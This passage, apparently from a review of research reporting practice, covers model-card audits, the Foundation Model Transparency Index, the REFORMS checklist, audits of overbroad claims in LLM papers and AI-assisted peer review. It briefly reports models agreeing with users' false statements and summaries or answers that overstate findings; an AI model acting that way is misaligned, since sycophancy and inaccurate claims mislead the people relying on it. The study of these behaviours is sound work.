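| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers were thus more than four times as likely to describe how they trained a model as to describe its limits. A keyword search can miss limits described under other headings, so the figure for limitations may be somewhat low, but this is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Over time, the training and environmental sections were becoming more common and most others less common.

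Liang and colleagues then analysed the content of the completed sections. Of the sections on uses, 58.2% described what the model was for, and only 8.1% discussed misapplications, the category that includes out-of-scope uses. Evaluation sections tended to give one score for a whole test set, although Mitchell and colleagues had mainly asked for disaggregated results. Of the limitations sections, 30.1% discussed limits of the data and 27.2% limits of the model. Disclaimers, such as a warning that a model is not for clinical diagnosis, appeared in 11.6% of limitations sections overall but in 89.2% of those for the 100 most downloaded models. Developers with many users evidently took more care to warn them, though disclaimers often give little information about what the model can and cannot do.

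Hugging Face's research found that developers consider the sections on limitations and uses the hardest to write. By contrast, nearly 85% of the environmental sections came from tools that build a model and write part of its card automatically. Similar tools could record the model version and test settings, which the software already has, but not the reasons for expecting a result to hold elsewhere.

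Developers also have some incentive to write a detailed card. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had short ones or none, and downloads of those models rose moderately over the next three weeks compared with similar models. A card took about 40 minutes to write, but a Hugging Face employee with a background in AI research wrote them all, and other people might need longer.

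All the cards in the audit predate ChatGPT's release. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) is more recent but much smaller, with a sample of 100 Hugging Face cards. More than 90% of them covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, and roughly 60% covered out-of-scope uses. The two audits used different categories and samples, so comparing their percentages does not show whether documentation has improved since 2022.

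### System cards and the Transparency Index

Large developers now often publish a longer document, usually called a system card, when they release a model. It may contain dozens of test results on subjects such as dangerous capabilities, deception and resistance to misuse. These empirical findings have a limited scope because a developer tests one version of a model under certain elicitation settings, and the product users receive may have different instructions, tools or safety filters. Anyone relying on a safety result needs to know whether the tested system and the released one are the same.

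*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, giving one point for each of 100 indicators that a company's public information satisfied. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the three years of the index, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The fall from 58 to about 40 is not a like-for-like comparison, because Wan and colleagues introduced 55 new indicators, altered 36, kept only 9 unchanged, and deliberately made several stricter. Lower participation also affects the comparison, since companies had used their 2024 reports to publish new information, which raised their scores. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports on themselves, compared with 74% the year before.

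The group of companies also changed. The four scored for the first time averaged 21.5, while the published figures imply an average of about 49 for the nine scored before. But some of the decline is real. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but did not in 2025. The index is better evidence that transparency was low in 2025 than of exactly how much it declined.

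None of the 100 indicators specifically covers whether a company states the version and settings behind each safety result. The closest indicator, on external reproducibility, requires a company to publish the code and prompts for its risk evaluations, and only IBM did. Only four of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. These figures show that outsiders can rarely repeat a safety test under the original conditions. They don't measure how many system cards omit the version and settings, because a card could state both clearly and still fail the reproducibility indicator.

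Companies disclosed more about what their models can do. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results, though only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't check whether a model saw the questions during training. If it did, its score may not hold even for new questions of the same kind.

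Every company published a log of changes to its model, but six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, had no public protocol for numbering and retiring versions. Wan and colleagues warned that customers of such companies may struggle to confirm they are using the right version. Readers who cannot identify the current version also cannot tell whether an old safety test applies to it. Another indicator covers quantization, the practice of storing a model's parameters with less precision so that it takes less computing power to run. A company that tests the full-precision model but serves a compressed one needs some reason to think the test results apply to the compressed model.

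The index assessed the companies' leading models as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which developers have since replaced. A newer assessment, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), finds uneven progress among 13 organizations and notes that developers increasingly share information privately. It covers how developers document the effects of their models after release, so it does not establish whether they report adequate test settings with their safety results.

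A developer could supply those settings in a few lines. For an invented chat model, an entry in a system card might read:

"The model agreed with a user's false statement in 6% of 1,000 conversations. We tested the version of 3 March with the standard system prompt, extended reasoning on and web search off. We have not repeated the test with reasoning off or since the update of 20 April."

A customer who runs the model without extended reasoning knows from this entry that the 6% may not apply. The developer could also write, "We expect a similar rate in our smaller model, which had the same training against sycophancy, but we have not tested it." That sentence extends the result to a second model and gives a reason, and anyone with access to that model could check the prediction.

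## The REFORMS checklist for science that uses machine learning

Researchers who complete the REFORMS checklist name the population their claim is about, explain why their sample is representative of it, and say where they do not expect the finding to hold. The NeurIPS checklist requires none of this directly. But REFORMS is for scientists who use machine learning to study something else, such as disease or voting, so it only partly suits research on how language models behave.

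Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2024) published the REFORMS checklist in *Science Advances*. It has 32 questions in eight modules, and its 19 authors come from computer science, data science, mathematics, the social sciences and biomedicine. They called the questions "reporting standards" in a 2023 preprint but "recommendations" in the journal version.

### The failures behind it

One paper reported that machine learning could predict hit songs with 97% accuracy, and *Scientific American* and Axios covered the result. The developers of the REFORMS checklist explained in a 2023 AI Snake Oil blog post, *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, that the model was tested on the same data it was trained on, or on similar data. It would have done far worse on new songs. This error, called data leakage, had affected hundreds of papers in dozens of fields. *Leakage and the reproducibility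 crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), by two of the developers, Kapoor and Narayanan, argued that existing checklists and model cards did not address leakage and that most checklists served only one research community.

Leakage also affected a sepsis prediction model that Epic, an American health technology company, released to hospitals nationwide. One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which usually happens after a sepsis diagnosis. The model's measured performance therefore did not carry over to patients not yet diagnosed, the patients for whom a prediction would be useful.

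The developers distinguished such errors of execution from errors of interpretation, in which the accuracy figure may be correct but authors overstate where and when the model works. A systematic review they cited found that papers on clinical prediction models commonly describe the models as suitable for clinical use without evidence from outside the test conditions.

Most of the 19 researchers had spoken at or helped organise a 2022 workshop on these problems. According to the *REFORMS* preprint (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), they started from the steps of a typical machine learning project and drew on three older checklists, one from NeurIPS 2020 and two from medicine. They then held a virtual discussion, edited the list together, dropped items that would apply to few studies, and independently flagged unclear wording. The checklist is a consensus among people who already worked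 on reproducibility, so it does not show whether other scientists would find it usable.

### The eight modules

For each item, authors give the section or page where they report the information, or explain why they left it out. The information can go in an appendix.

Module 1 covers the goals of the study. Module 2 covers what another researcher needs to rerun it, ideally including a script that produces every result. Reproducing results can be very hard. Two editors of a special issue on predicting children's life outcomes spent 13 months trying to reproduce its 12 papers and succeeded with seven. Modules 3 and 4 cover data quality and preparation. In Module 5, authors describe how they built, chose and tested their models. In Module 6, they explain why their study does not suffer from leakage and justify every input, which could have exposed the problem with antibiotics in Epic's model.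 Module 7 covers performance measures and uncertainty, and Module 8 covers generalizability and limitations.

### The six items on scope

Six items most directly concern the scope of a claim. The table gives each item's wording from the *REFORMS checklist template* alongside the closest part of a constraints-on-generality statement.

| Item | Wording | Nearest part of a generality statement |
|---|---|---|
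| 1a | "Population or distribution about which the scientific claim is made" | The target population |
| 1b | "Motivation for choosing this population or distribution" | None; it concerns why the population is worth studying |
| 3b | "Distribution or set from which the dataset is sampled" | The description of the sample |
| 3g | Justification that this set "is representative of the one about which the scientific claim is being made" | Why the sample represents the target population |
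| 8a | "Evidence of external validity" | The evidence or theory behind a wider claim |
| 8b | "Contexts in which the authors do not expect the study's findings to hold" | Known boundaries |

Under item 1a, researchers state the population of interest, such as "US children aged between 12 and 18", as distinct from the sample. Papers often leave this population unclear. The REFORMS website cites a study of a top sociology journal, which found that none of the journal's quantitative papers from 2018 described what they were trying to estimate in enough detail.

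Under 1b, authors might explain that nobody had yet studied a vaccine in the age group they chose. They can also say that they built their question around a dataset they already had, but the dataset then limits the population. For example, researchers who start from official data on all US counties can make claims about US counties. Similarly, a team could say that it tested three chat models because it already had access to them, but it would have to limit its claim to models that those three can represent.

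For 3b, authors describe the list or set they sampled from, and for 3g they connect the sample to the population in 1a. Kapoor and colleagues don't insist on random sampling. Authors can compare the sample's characteristics with the population's, or adjust for the differences statistically. An unrepresentative sample can still be suitable for comparisons within it. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that when the source is unrepresentative, a larger sample can narrow the confidence interval without reducing the bias.

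Evidence for 8a can be quantitative, such as a test on data from a new hospital, or theoretical, such as an argument from earlier research and the similarity between two settings. For the theoretical kind, Kapoor and colleagues cite the psychologists' 2017 proposal. They also point out that the evidence authors need depends on what they are claiming:

- **A pattern in the world.** One study found that the median active sender of US campaign emails in the 2020 election cycle used sensationalist clickbait in 37% of them. The finding generalizes if the rate is similar in other election cycles.
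- **A trained model.** Another team built a model to forecast influenza in a city and wanted medical centres to use it. This claim depends on whether the same model forecasts well in other years.
- **A method of training models.** A third team developed an algorithm for assigning refugees to places where they are likely to find work. In past data from the United States and Switzerland, it raised employment by roughly 40% to 70%. The team recommended the approach to governments but did not claim that they could use its particular trained model, so a later team could train a new one and still test the claim.

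The NeurIPS guideline on claims refers only to "other settings". Authors will find it easier to say what those settings are if they first decide which of these kinds of claim their paper makes.

Item 8b is the closest to a constraint on generality, and Kapoor and colleagues name constraints-on-generality statements when they explain it. The item is worded as a prediction, but the template's guidelines call for examples of settings where the claims "do not hold", so an author could answer with failures already observed.

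### What a generality statement adds

An author who answers all six items well has written most of a constraints-on-generality statement. The main omission is that authors need not say which parts of their procedure a replication must keep and which it may change. Under Modules 2 and 5, they only record the software, settings and steps they used. Under 3a, they report when and where they collected the data, and Kapoor and colleagues advise them to mention any risk that a model's performance will decline over time, but no item has them state which later changes would put the result in doubt.

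REFORMS also has no counterpart to the psychologists' stock sentence, so readers can't infer anything from a condition that authors leave out of 8b.

Simons and colleagues wanted the target population stated in the discussion section, where readers of the paper would see it, but authors can publish their REFORMS answers as supplementary material. None of the six items requires the abstract to match the population given in item 1a. The first item of the NeurIPS checklist does cover the abstract, so each checklist covers something the other omits.

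### A completed example

To show how to use the form, its developers filled it in for a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues, which found racial bias in a commercial algorithm that predicted patients' medical costs. The completed form, titled *Checklist for reporting ML-based science*, marks eight of the 32 items as not reported, including 3g and 8b. The study came out before the checklist existed, so Obermeyer and colleagues had no such instructions to follow.

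For item 1a, the developers had to infer the population because the study did not state it explicitly. They chose Black and White adults in US health systems that use risk prediction tools, based on a remark that such tools cover roughly 200 million people a year. The data came from one large academic hospital. The study didn't justify treating that hospital's patients as representative, so the developers made up an answer to 3g in which the patients' age, income and health resemble national figures.

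The evidence for 8a looks very strong for the algorithm studied, whose manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and confirmed the result. But the population in 1a also includes patients whose health systems use other algorithms. For those patients, the only support in the completed form is an argument, which Obermeyer and colleagues left implicit, that similar cost-predicting algorithms should have the same bias.

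The developers' sample answer to 8b is weaker than the item. It limits the study to 2013–2015 and adds that the bias "might increase or decrease" later as differences in access to health care change. That is consistent with any later result, just like "may not generalize to larger models". A more useful answer would make a prediction that another team could test, such as "We expect less bias in algorithms that predict illness instead of cost."

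### Whether a study of language models counts

ML-based science uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Kapoor and colleagues exclude research on machine learning methods, such as "a typical NeurIPS paper", because its main aim is to improve methods and the model's performance is often the claim itself. They also exclude commercial prediction, such as predicting ad clicks, as well as simulations and traditional statistical modelling. Within ML-based science, they expect the checklist to be less useful for research that searches for new materials or makes predictions that are easy to check in the laboratory.

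If political scientists use a language model to label 50,000 campaign emails and then report how many are manipulative, their study is ML-based science because they are using the model as a measuring instrument. A team that invents a training technique and shows that it raises benchmark scores is doing methods research.

The experiment in which a chat model gave way to a professor's opinion is harder to classify. The researchers have a scientific question and aren't trying to improve a method, but they are studying the model itself. The definition probably covers the experiment if they draw a conclusion about chat models in general, since they would then be using one model's answers as evidence about a population. If they report only how often one product gave way, the definition fits less well. In a footnote, Kapoor and colleagues call foundation models (large general-purpose models, including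 those behind chatbots) a "grey area" and leave authors and referees to decide whether the checklist is useful.

The scope items would be useful for the professor experiment. Under item 1a, the authors would have to say which chat models they mean, and under item 3g, they would have to explain why the tested model represents them. Much of Modules 5 and 6 would not apply, because those items concern how researchers trained their own model, and the provider of a closed model may not reveal how it was trained. Newer checklists also exist for papers that test language models.

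Anyone who does use REFORMS for such a study could read the word "dataset" too narrowly. In the professor experiment, a researcher could take it to mean only the 500 questions, explain in 3b and 3g where they came from and why they are typical, and never mention the choice of model. Researchers should answer both items twice, once for the questions and once for the models.

### Use since publication

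There is little sign that journals have adopted REFORMS. The EQUATOR Network, which collects reporting guidelines for health research, includes it in its online library, but researchers need not follow it. The library's entry, last updated in October 2024, lists the checklist as applying to the data, methods and statistical analyses of a report. The entry does not mention the discussion section, where authors usually say how far a finding extends.

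No journal appears to require REFORMS. The project's website suggests that journals could require it, but names none that do. Some publishers use other checklists. According to *Consolidated Reporting Guidelines for Prognostic and Diagnostic Machine Learning Models (CREMLS)*, all JMIR Publications journals have officially adopted CREMLS, a checklist for models that diagnose illness or predict its course. Nature has its own *Machine Learning Checklist*, and authors must complete every field.

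There also appear to be no published REFORMS checklists from researchers outside the group, and no audit of how authors answer the questions. The nearest evidence comes from *Methodological and reporting quality of machine learning studies on cancer diagnosis* (2025), which compared published cancer studies with the CREMLS items. Of these studies, 98% reported testing their model on data from the same source, but none gave the information needed to detect later changes in the data, and 62% did not report any bias that their data collection might have introduced. These figures describe what the papers contain, so they don't show how carefully the authors would have answered a form.

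Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that another set of standards "might seem burdensome", especially since REFORMS adds to a field's existing requirements, so a medical researcher might have to complete both it and a medical checklist. They justified the burden by the number of errors across fields, and said that they had removed some items to save authors time. They also suggested that authors and referees decide which items are relevant instead of following every one strictly. This makes the checklist easier to complete, but it lets an author decide that item 8b is not relevant. In their blog post, the developers called a checklist "far from enough" to fix the problems of ML-based science.

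A form with 32 questions may also go unread. The completed example runs to eight pages, and most reviewers did not report that the 2019 NeurIPS checklist helped them. Kapoor and colleagues cite systematic reviews that link checklists to better reporting in clinical trials and preclinical research. Checklists can have this benefit even if referees don't read them, since authors may improve the paper while filling them in. A referee who wants to check scope can start with the six items in the table, and authors can make this easier by copying their answers to 1a and 8b into the discussion section.

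## Checking the title and abstract against the models tested

Authors can complete every form honestly and still publish an abstract that claims too much. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a medical team tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model from 2024. The prompts contain no worked examples, and the model has no web search or other tools. The team's abstract concludes, "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis."

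Suppose the rest of the paper is careful. The team names the exact model version in its methods section, releases its code, reports error bars, and says under Limitations that it tested one model and that the findings may not generalize to others. It can answer yes to the NeurIPS items on claims and limitations in good faith, and it can limit its claim in a REFORMS supplement without changing the abstract. A strict reviewer could object to the abstract under the NeurIPS item on claims, but would first have to compare the abstract with the list of models tested, which no form requires.

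### Comparing each claim with the test

The comparison takes three steps.

1. Copy out every sentence in the title and abstract that reports a result or draws a conclusion, and underline its subject. Skip background such as "Doctors increasingly consult language models." If a subject like "these models" could mean either the tested models or language models in general, assume the broader meaning, because many readers will.
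2. From the methods section and appendices, list the exact model versions, the test dates and the elicitation settings. Write "not stated" wherever the paper doesn't give one.
3. For each subject, work out what it includes that the list does not. Then look for a reason in the paper to expect the same result there.

Here is how this might go for the diagnosis study, if the model had found the right diagnosis in 41% of 200 written cases.

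| Claim | Subject | What the team tested | Possible rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" | All large language models | One small model from 2024 | "GPT-4o mini misses most diagnoses in written cases" |
| "The model was correct in 41% of cases" | The tested model | That model, without tools; date not stated | Add the version, the month and "without web search" |
| "AI is not ready for hospital use" | All AI systems that a hospital might use | One model answering written cases by itself | "We advise against using this model alone for diagnosis" |

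The team doesn't have to narrow every claim. If it has a reason to expect the same errors from other small models, it can say so in the abstract and add that it has not tested them.

The verb matters as well as the subject. "A language model can diagnose rare diseases" claims only that at least one model can, so a test of one model can support it. "Language models cannot diagnose rare diseases" is a claim about all of them, and a success by any other model would refute it. Authors who report a failure therefore need to be especially careful about the subject. "Language models struggle with rare diseases" is what linguists call a generic, and it is harder to judge because it could mean some models, most or all.

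### How often abstracts generalize to a whole class

Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a database of research papers, for work published between January 2022 and April 2026 that mentioned terms such as "LLM" or "ChatGPT". Of the 112,303 papers they found, 18,574 tested at least one named language model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. They sorted papers into five fields (medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning) and a sixth category for the rest.

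They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw a conclusion about AI or language models as a class (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%). The odds of doing so rose by 23% with each year of publication. If 40% of abstracts did so in one year, about 45% would the next. Over much the same period, authors in natural language processing became more likely to mention scope in their Limitations sections. The two studies cover different papers, but they suggest that mentioning scope more often in Limitations sections does not necessarily lead to narrower abstracts.

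Gringras and Salahshoor could also analyse the full text of about a quarter of the papers. Only 18.4% of these gave the date of the test (28% in medicine and 5% in coding), with no sign of improvement over time. Of the 524 full texts about models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% reported whether it was on, compared with 2.2% of abstracts about such models. Only 36 of 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied to their main model. The full texts were not a random sample, and reporting differs between journals. In an earlier audit that Gringras and Salahshoor cite, 50.9% of medical papers in leading journals gave the date. Still, a reviewer who lists versions, dates and settings should expect to write "not stated" often.

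Some papers don't make clear which model they tested. The audit classed the most capable model tested as GPT-3.5 or older in 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025, but only 174 of those 810 named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others used only the name "ChatGPT", which the audit treated as GPT-3.5 by default, although by 2025 it could have meant any of several models.

Authors also tend to test models that are no longer the best available. The audit measured this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The best model in the median paper was 10.45 points behind the leading model at the time of testing, a little less than the typical gap between two major generations. But when a paper gave no test date, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a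 score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points, so the size of the lag is quite uncertain.

### How a language model coded the abstracts

Gringras and Salahshoor could not afford to have people read all these papers, so they had a language model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, read each title and abstract and record whether the conclusion was about the tested model or about language models as a class. They had planned to use gpt-5.4-mini but switched, mainly to save money. On papers that people had also coded, DeepSeek's answers to this question agreed more closely with the human coding, with a kappa of 0.72 against 0.48 for gpt-5.4-mini.

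To validate the coding, the two authors independently coded papers from a sample of 450. Their kappa on this question was 0.76 for the 177 papers they both considered eligible. A language model directed by one author then applied the coding rules to settle their disagreements, although the registered plan called for an independent third person. Of the resulting 231 reference papers, 53.2% made class-level claims.

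DeepSeek flagged only about 42% of the abstracts as class-level, and the published 52.5% corrects for its errors. When checked against the reference papers, it found about three quarters of the class-level abstracts and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others. If 525 of 1,000 abstracts were class-level, DeepSeek would therefore find about 395 of them and wrongly flag about 20 others, for a total of about 415, or 42%.

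"About half" is a safer summary than 52.5%. The estimate would be 50.2% with only one author's labels as the reference and 58.6% with only the other's, which is outside the published interval. DeepSeek changed its answer on 11% of the 151 papers it coded twice with the same instructions. The sixth category had only two reference papers, and leaving it uncorrected lowers the overall estimate to 48.5%.

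The evidence for the rise over time is stronger. People coded 42.4% of the reference papers from 2022–2024 as class-level, and 59.9% of those from 2025–2026. DeepSeek was about equally accurate in both periods.

These figures don't measure the rate of unjustified claims, because the coding had only two categories. A team that tested twenty leading models from many developers and a team that tested only GPT-4o mini would count the same if both wrote about "LLMs". A mismatch also doesn't make a result false, as Gringras and Salahshoor point out. They did not rerun any experiments, and a newer model might fail at diagnosis too. A reviewer who finds a mismatch can therefore say that the paper doesn't support its claim, but not that the claim is wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor had also expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested more outdated models than papers with positive ones,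 but they found no clear difference.

Gringras and Salahshoor have released FrontierLag, a free tool that takes a paper's identifier and reports how the abstract frames the conclusion. The coding misses about a quarter of class-level abstracts, so a reviewer still needs to read the abstract even if the tool finds nothing wrong.

### Asking whether a claim depends on generalization

Michaelov and colleagues propose a checklist of three questions that conferences could adopt. In the first, authors say whether any main result or claim states or implies that an existing model's behaviour generalizes, or depends on it doing so. They can answer no if they used a model only to suggest solutions that they then verified by other means, or if they claim only that one system behaved in a certain way at one time. They must answer yes if they expect the behaviour to happen again or attribute a capacity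 or trait to the model. Even the narrower title "GPT-4o mini misses most diagnoses in written cases" would require answering yes.

Authors who answer yes then say whether the system is clearly identified, known to be stable and available for others to check. For an open-weight model, they should at least provide a link and a download date. A model available only through a chat page or an API usually fails this test, unless the provider guarantees that the whole system will not change. Authors can still answer no if they have a strong justification, such as studying how people use a popular product.

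For the third question, authors state whether they have enough information about the model to support their kind of claim. Michaelov and colleagues argue that authors who use closed models often don't, even if the version never changes. One reason is that outsiders can't separate the language model from the rest of the product.

The other reason is that researchers can't learn everything about a model from the text it produces. To test a model's grammar, for example, they can compare the probabilities it gives to a correct sentence and to an almost identical incorrect one. Researchers generally can't get these probabilities from closed models, so they have to ask the model which sentence is correct. That is a different task, and it favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models. A closed model could therefore score higher than an open one because it is better at answering questions, even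 if its grammar is no better.

| Aim of the study | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a behaviour can occur | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only if the version is stable | Sufficient |
| Compare models | Only if researchers can also separate the model from the rest of the product | Sufficient |
| Explain behaviour from a model's internal workings | Not possible | Sometimes; may also need training data or code |

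One objection is that many of the most capable models are closed. Michaelov and colleagues reply that reported scores alone don't justify choosing a closed model, because the comparisons behind them may be unreliable. They accept closed models for research on how deployed systems affect people. Their reply is convincing for studies that try to explain why a model behaves as it does, but less so for measurement. A hospital deciding whether to buy a product needs to know how well it works now, and a result reported with its test date is useful even if it soon becomes outdated.

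The first question is useful because NeurIPS does not ask authors whether their claims depend on generalization. But a yes could mean anything from "this model would do the same tomorrow" to "language models in general do this", and authors don't have to say which they mean or where they expect the result to fail. A team that tested one open model could provide the link and the date, answer yes to all three questions and keep "language models" in its title, unless a reviewer applied the third question strictly.

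The second question is about reproducibility, not generality. A team that tested five closed products from five developers would probably have to answer no, yet it would have better evidence about language models in general than a team that tested a single open model.

### VERSIO-AI

Gringras and Salahshoor propose their own form, VERSIO-AI, which adapts the general approach of REFORMS to papers that test existing language models. Its 13 items fall into four groups:

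- **The model:** exact version, provider and means of access, and dates of testing.
- **The comparison:** why the authors chose a model of this tier (such as a "mini" version or a flagship), what level of capability their claims concern, and what they compared the model with.
- **The settings:** reasoning mode, reasoning effort, tools, any software built around the model, and prompting strategy.
- **The results:** sampling options, number of runs, and whether the conclusions match the evidence.

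Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that journals reject a paper without review if it fails any of three items. Authors would have to give the exact model version, say whether reasoning was on (if the model has such a mode), and declare a "capability frame" that fits the model. The frame can be the frontier (the most capable models available), deployment, or one tier of models. Authors who tested gpt-5.4-mini and claimed to describe the frontier would fail, but they could pass if they declared a deployment frame. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that these items would add about two sentences to most papers, such as "We tested gpt-5.4-mini with reasoning off. Our conclusions concern low-cost models in everyday use, not the most capable models available."

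An author who completes the whole form records nearly everything a reviewer needs for the second step of the comparison. The item on choosing a tier is also useful because the NeurIPS checklist has no equivalent.

However, the capability frame only describes how capable the models are. A team that tested only one developer's flagship model could declare a frontier frame and write that "frontier models" cannot do a task. This claim might fail the item on whether conclusions match the evidence, but that item isn't one of the three that would lead to rejection. No item specifically requires a reason to expect the same result in untested models.

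The form is also unfinished. Gringras and Salahshoor say they have not yet reconciled its rule with the one in its separate specification, under which journals would reject papers that omit the model version or the test date. They have invited comments and expect to revise the item on the capability frame. They do not estimate how much the form would change what authors write.

### When a language model summarizes the paper

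Even if an abstract is careful, a summary of it may not be. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten language models. The models summarized 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and some also summarized 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it was a generic statement, used the present tense or recommended an action.

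For instance, certain weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in one study of young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's output described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients and left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. In summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, the number rose to between 46 and 93, depending on the model and the prompt. The Claude models' summaries stayed much closer to the abstracts and did not differ significantly from them. Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Setting the randomness of the output to its minimum cut the odds by 76% compared with a more typical setting.

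Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broad conclusions were justified. A broader conclusion may be true, but the reader of a summary can't tell that it wasn't in the original paper.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared machine summaries of the medical articles with expert summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*. Their abstract reports that "LLM summaries were nearly five times more likely to contain broad generalizations". This sentence is a good test of the three-step comparison because its subject is LLM summaries, but this part of the study covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. It did not include Claude, the main exception in the rest of the study. Elsewhere in the abstract, they write more carefully of "most LLMs" and "many widely used LLMs". The "nearly five times" figure is also a ratio of odds, which is larger than the ratio of probabilities.

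Live Science then broadened the claim in *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*. It reported that, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries, versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than experts to oversimplify findings. But the comparison with experts used only 600 machine summaries, none from a Llama model.

Developers have since replaced the models in that study, and no one appears to have repeated it with the models of late 2026. Two later studies provide indirect evidence. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate conclusions from psychology and medicine. Laypeople rated generics as more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did, and the two chatbots rated them higher still. The chatbots were not always naive, since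 DeepSeek often justified its ratings by citing related findings or scientific consensus. The study did not test conclusions about AI, but it suggests that readers may interpret "language models fail at diagnosis" more broadly than its author intended.

The other study, Zyskind's *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), used current models on a related task. Zyskind asked six OpenAI and Anthropic systems, including GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had already studied the questions in 40 newly accepted papers. In ordinary answers, the systems claimed 43 times that a cited paper nearly answered the question, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When the systems checked the cited papers separately, with the full text where available, they rejected 31 of the 34. Across 22 models, the more capable ones were better at judging whether a question was still open, but their ordinary answers differed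 more from their judgments.

Zyskind did not test how well models check abstracts, but a reviewer who uses a model for this should probably have it compare each claim with the methods section separately, instead of asking it whether the whole abstract is accurate.

Spitale and Germani (2026) argue in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* that AI literature tools should report how much information a summary left out and how easily a reader could recover it. A reader who notices that a summary omits the date a model was tested can look for it in the paper, but more than four out of five full texts in Gringras and Salahshoor's audit did not give one.

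## Whether reviewers penalise narrower claims

Conferences tell reviewers not to punish authors for admitting limitations. Yet in a large experiment, AI reviewers gave papers lower scores when the same results came with narrower claims. The evidence on human reviewers is weaker, because they often criticise papers for testing too little, but this doesn't show that they punish authors for admitting it.

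Some authors do expect reviewers to penalise candour. One researcher told Smith and colleagues that they disclosed only a few limitations so as not to give reviewers "fuel" to "trash their paper". Suppose two teams each test one chat model, and one team writes "chat models" in its abstract while the other names the model. The studies are equally narrow, so a reviewer who marks down only the team that named its model is penalising candour, whereas marking down both papers for testing a single model would be a judgement of the studies.

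### What venues tell reviewers

NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers for its Evaluations and Datasets track that they should generally reward authors, not punish them, for being open about limitations. ACL (2023) gave similar advice in the year its conference began to require a Limitations section. It argued that rewarding only the positive aspects of research encourages hype and damages the field's credibility.

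The current ACL Rolling Review guidelines also protect narrow claims. Reviewers should ask whether the authors have scoped their claim appropriately. They should not treat a niche topic as a weakness, or object that a method tested only on a language other than English may not generalize, since the same is true of work tested only on English. A missing experiment or comparison with a closed model is a reason to reject a paper only if the authors' claim depends on it. So narrowing a claim reduces the evidence that a reviewer can fairly demand. Since October 2024, authors have been able to report common problems with their reviews to the area chair.

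AAAI asks reviewers about scope most directly. In its 2026 instructions, it asks whether the paper clearly describes "the limitations (in scope and generalizability) of its conclusions" and whether the results support the claims. Under these instructions, an author who says nothing about scope should do worse than one who explains it.

Reviewers in the Evaluations and Datasets track check which claims the authors say a new dataset can support, under what assumptions and with what limits. For example, a set of written medical cases might support claims about exam questions but not about safety in a hospital. This check covers what a dataset can measure but not which models a finding applies to.

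The NeurIPS (2026) main-track criteria cover whether claims are well supported and whether authors are honest about strengths and weaknesses, but they do not mention generalizability. They also include significance, which gives authors a reason to claim more. If a paper's main contribution is a negative result, NeurIPS sets a high bar for significance and says that a result about something few people need does not meet it.

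The medical team's paper on GPT-4o mini would therefore seem more important if it kept its claim about LLMs in general than if it named the model. A careful reviewer could reject the broad version as unsupported and the narrow one as insignificant. But a reviewer who never compared the broad claim with the list of models tested might accept it, so the team has a reason to risk making it.

### Responding to a claim that is too broad

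A reviewer who finds an overstated claim can ask the authors to narrow it or justify it. ACL Rolling Review advises reviewers to be specific, and "The evaluation is too narrow" leaves the authors to guess what would satisfy the reviewer. A more useful comment would be:

"The abstract says that LLMs fail at diagnosis, but you tested only GPT-4o mini, without tools. Please name the model in the abstract, or explain why you expect the same result from other models."

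The authors can narrow the claim without running new experiments. The reviewer can then still ask whether a finding about GPT-4o mini is important enough to publish, but should no longer count the missing models as an error. If the authors insist on the broad claim, the reviewer can fairly ask for results on more models, because the claim depends on them.

### How AI reviewers reacted to scope wording

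Some conferences now use AI in reviewing. According to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025), the system for its 2026 conference uses a large reasoning model from OpenAI to analyse papers against AAAI's criteria and write reviews. NeurIPS bans reviewers in its Evaluations and Datasets track from using language models, but its main track ran an experiment with approved AI support in 2026.

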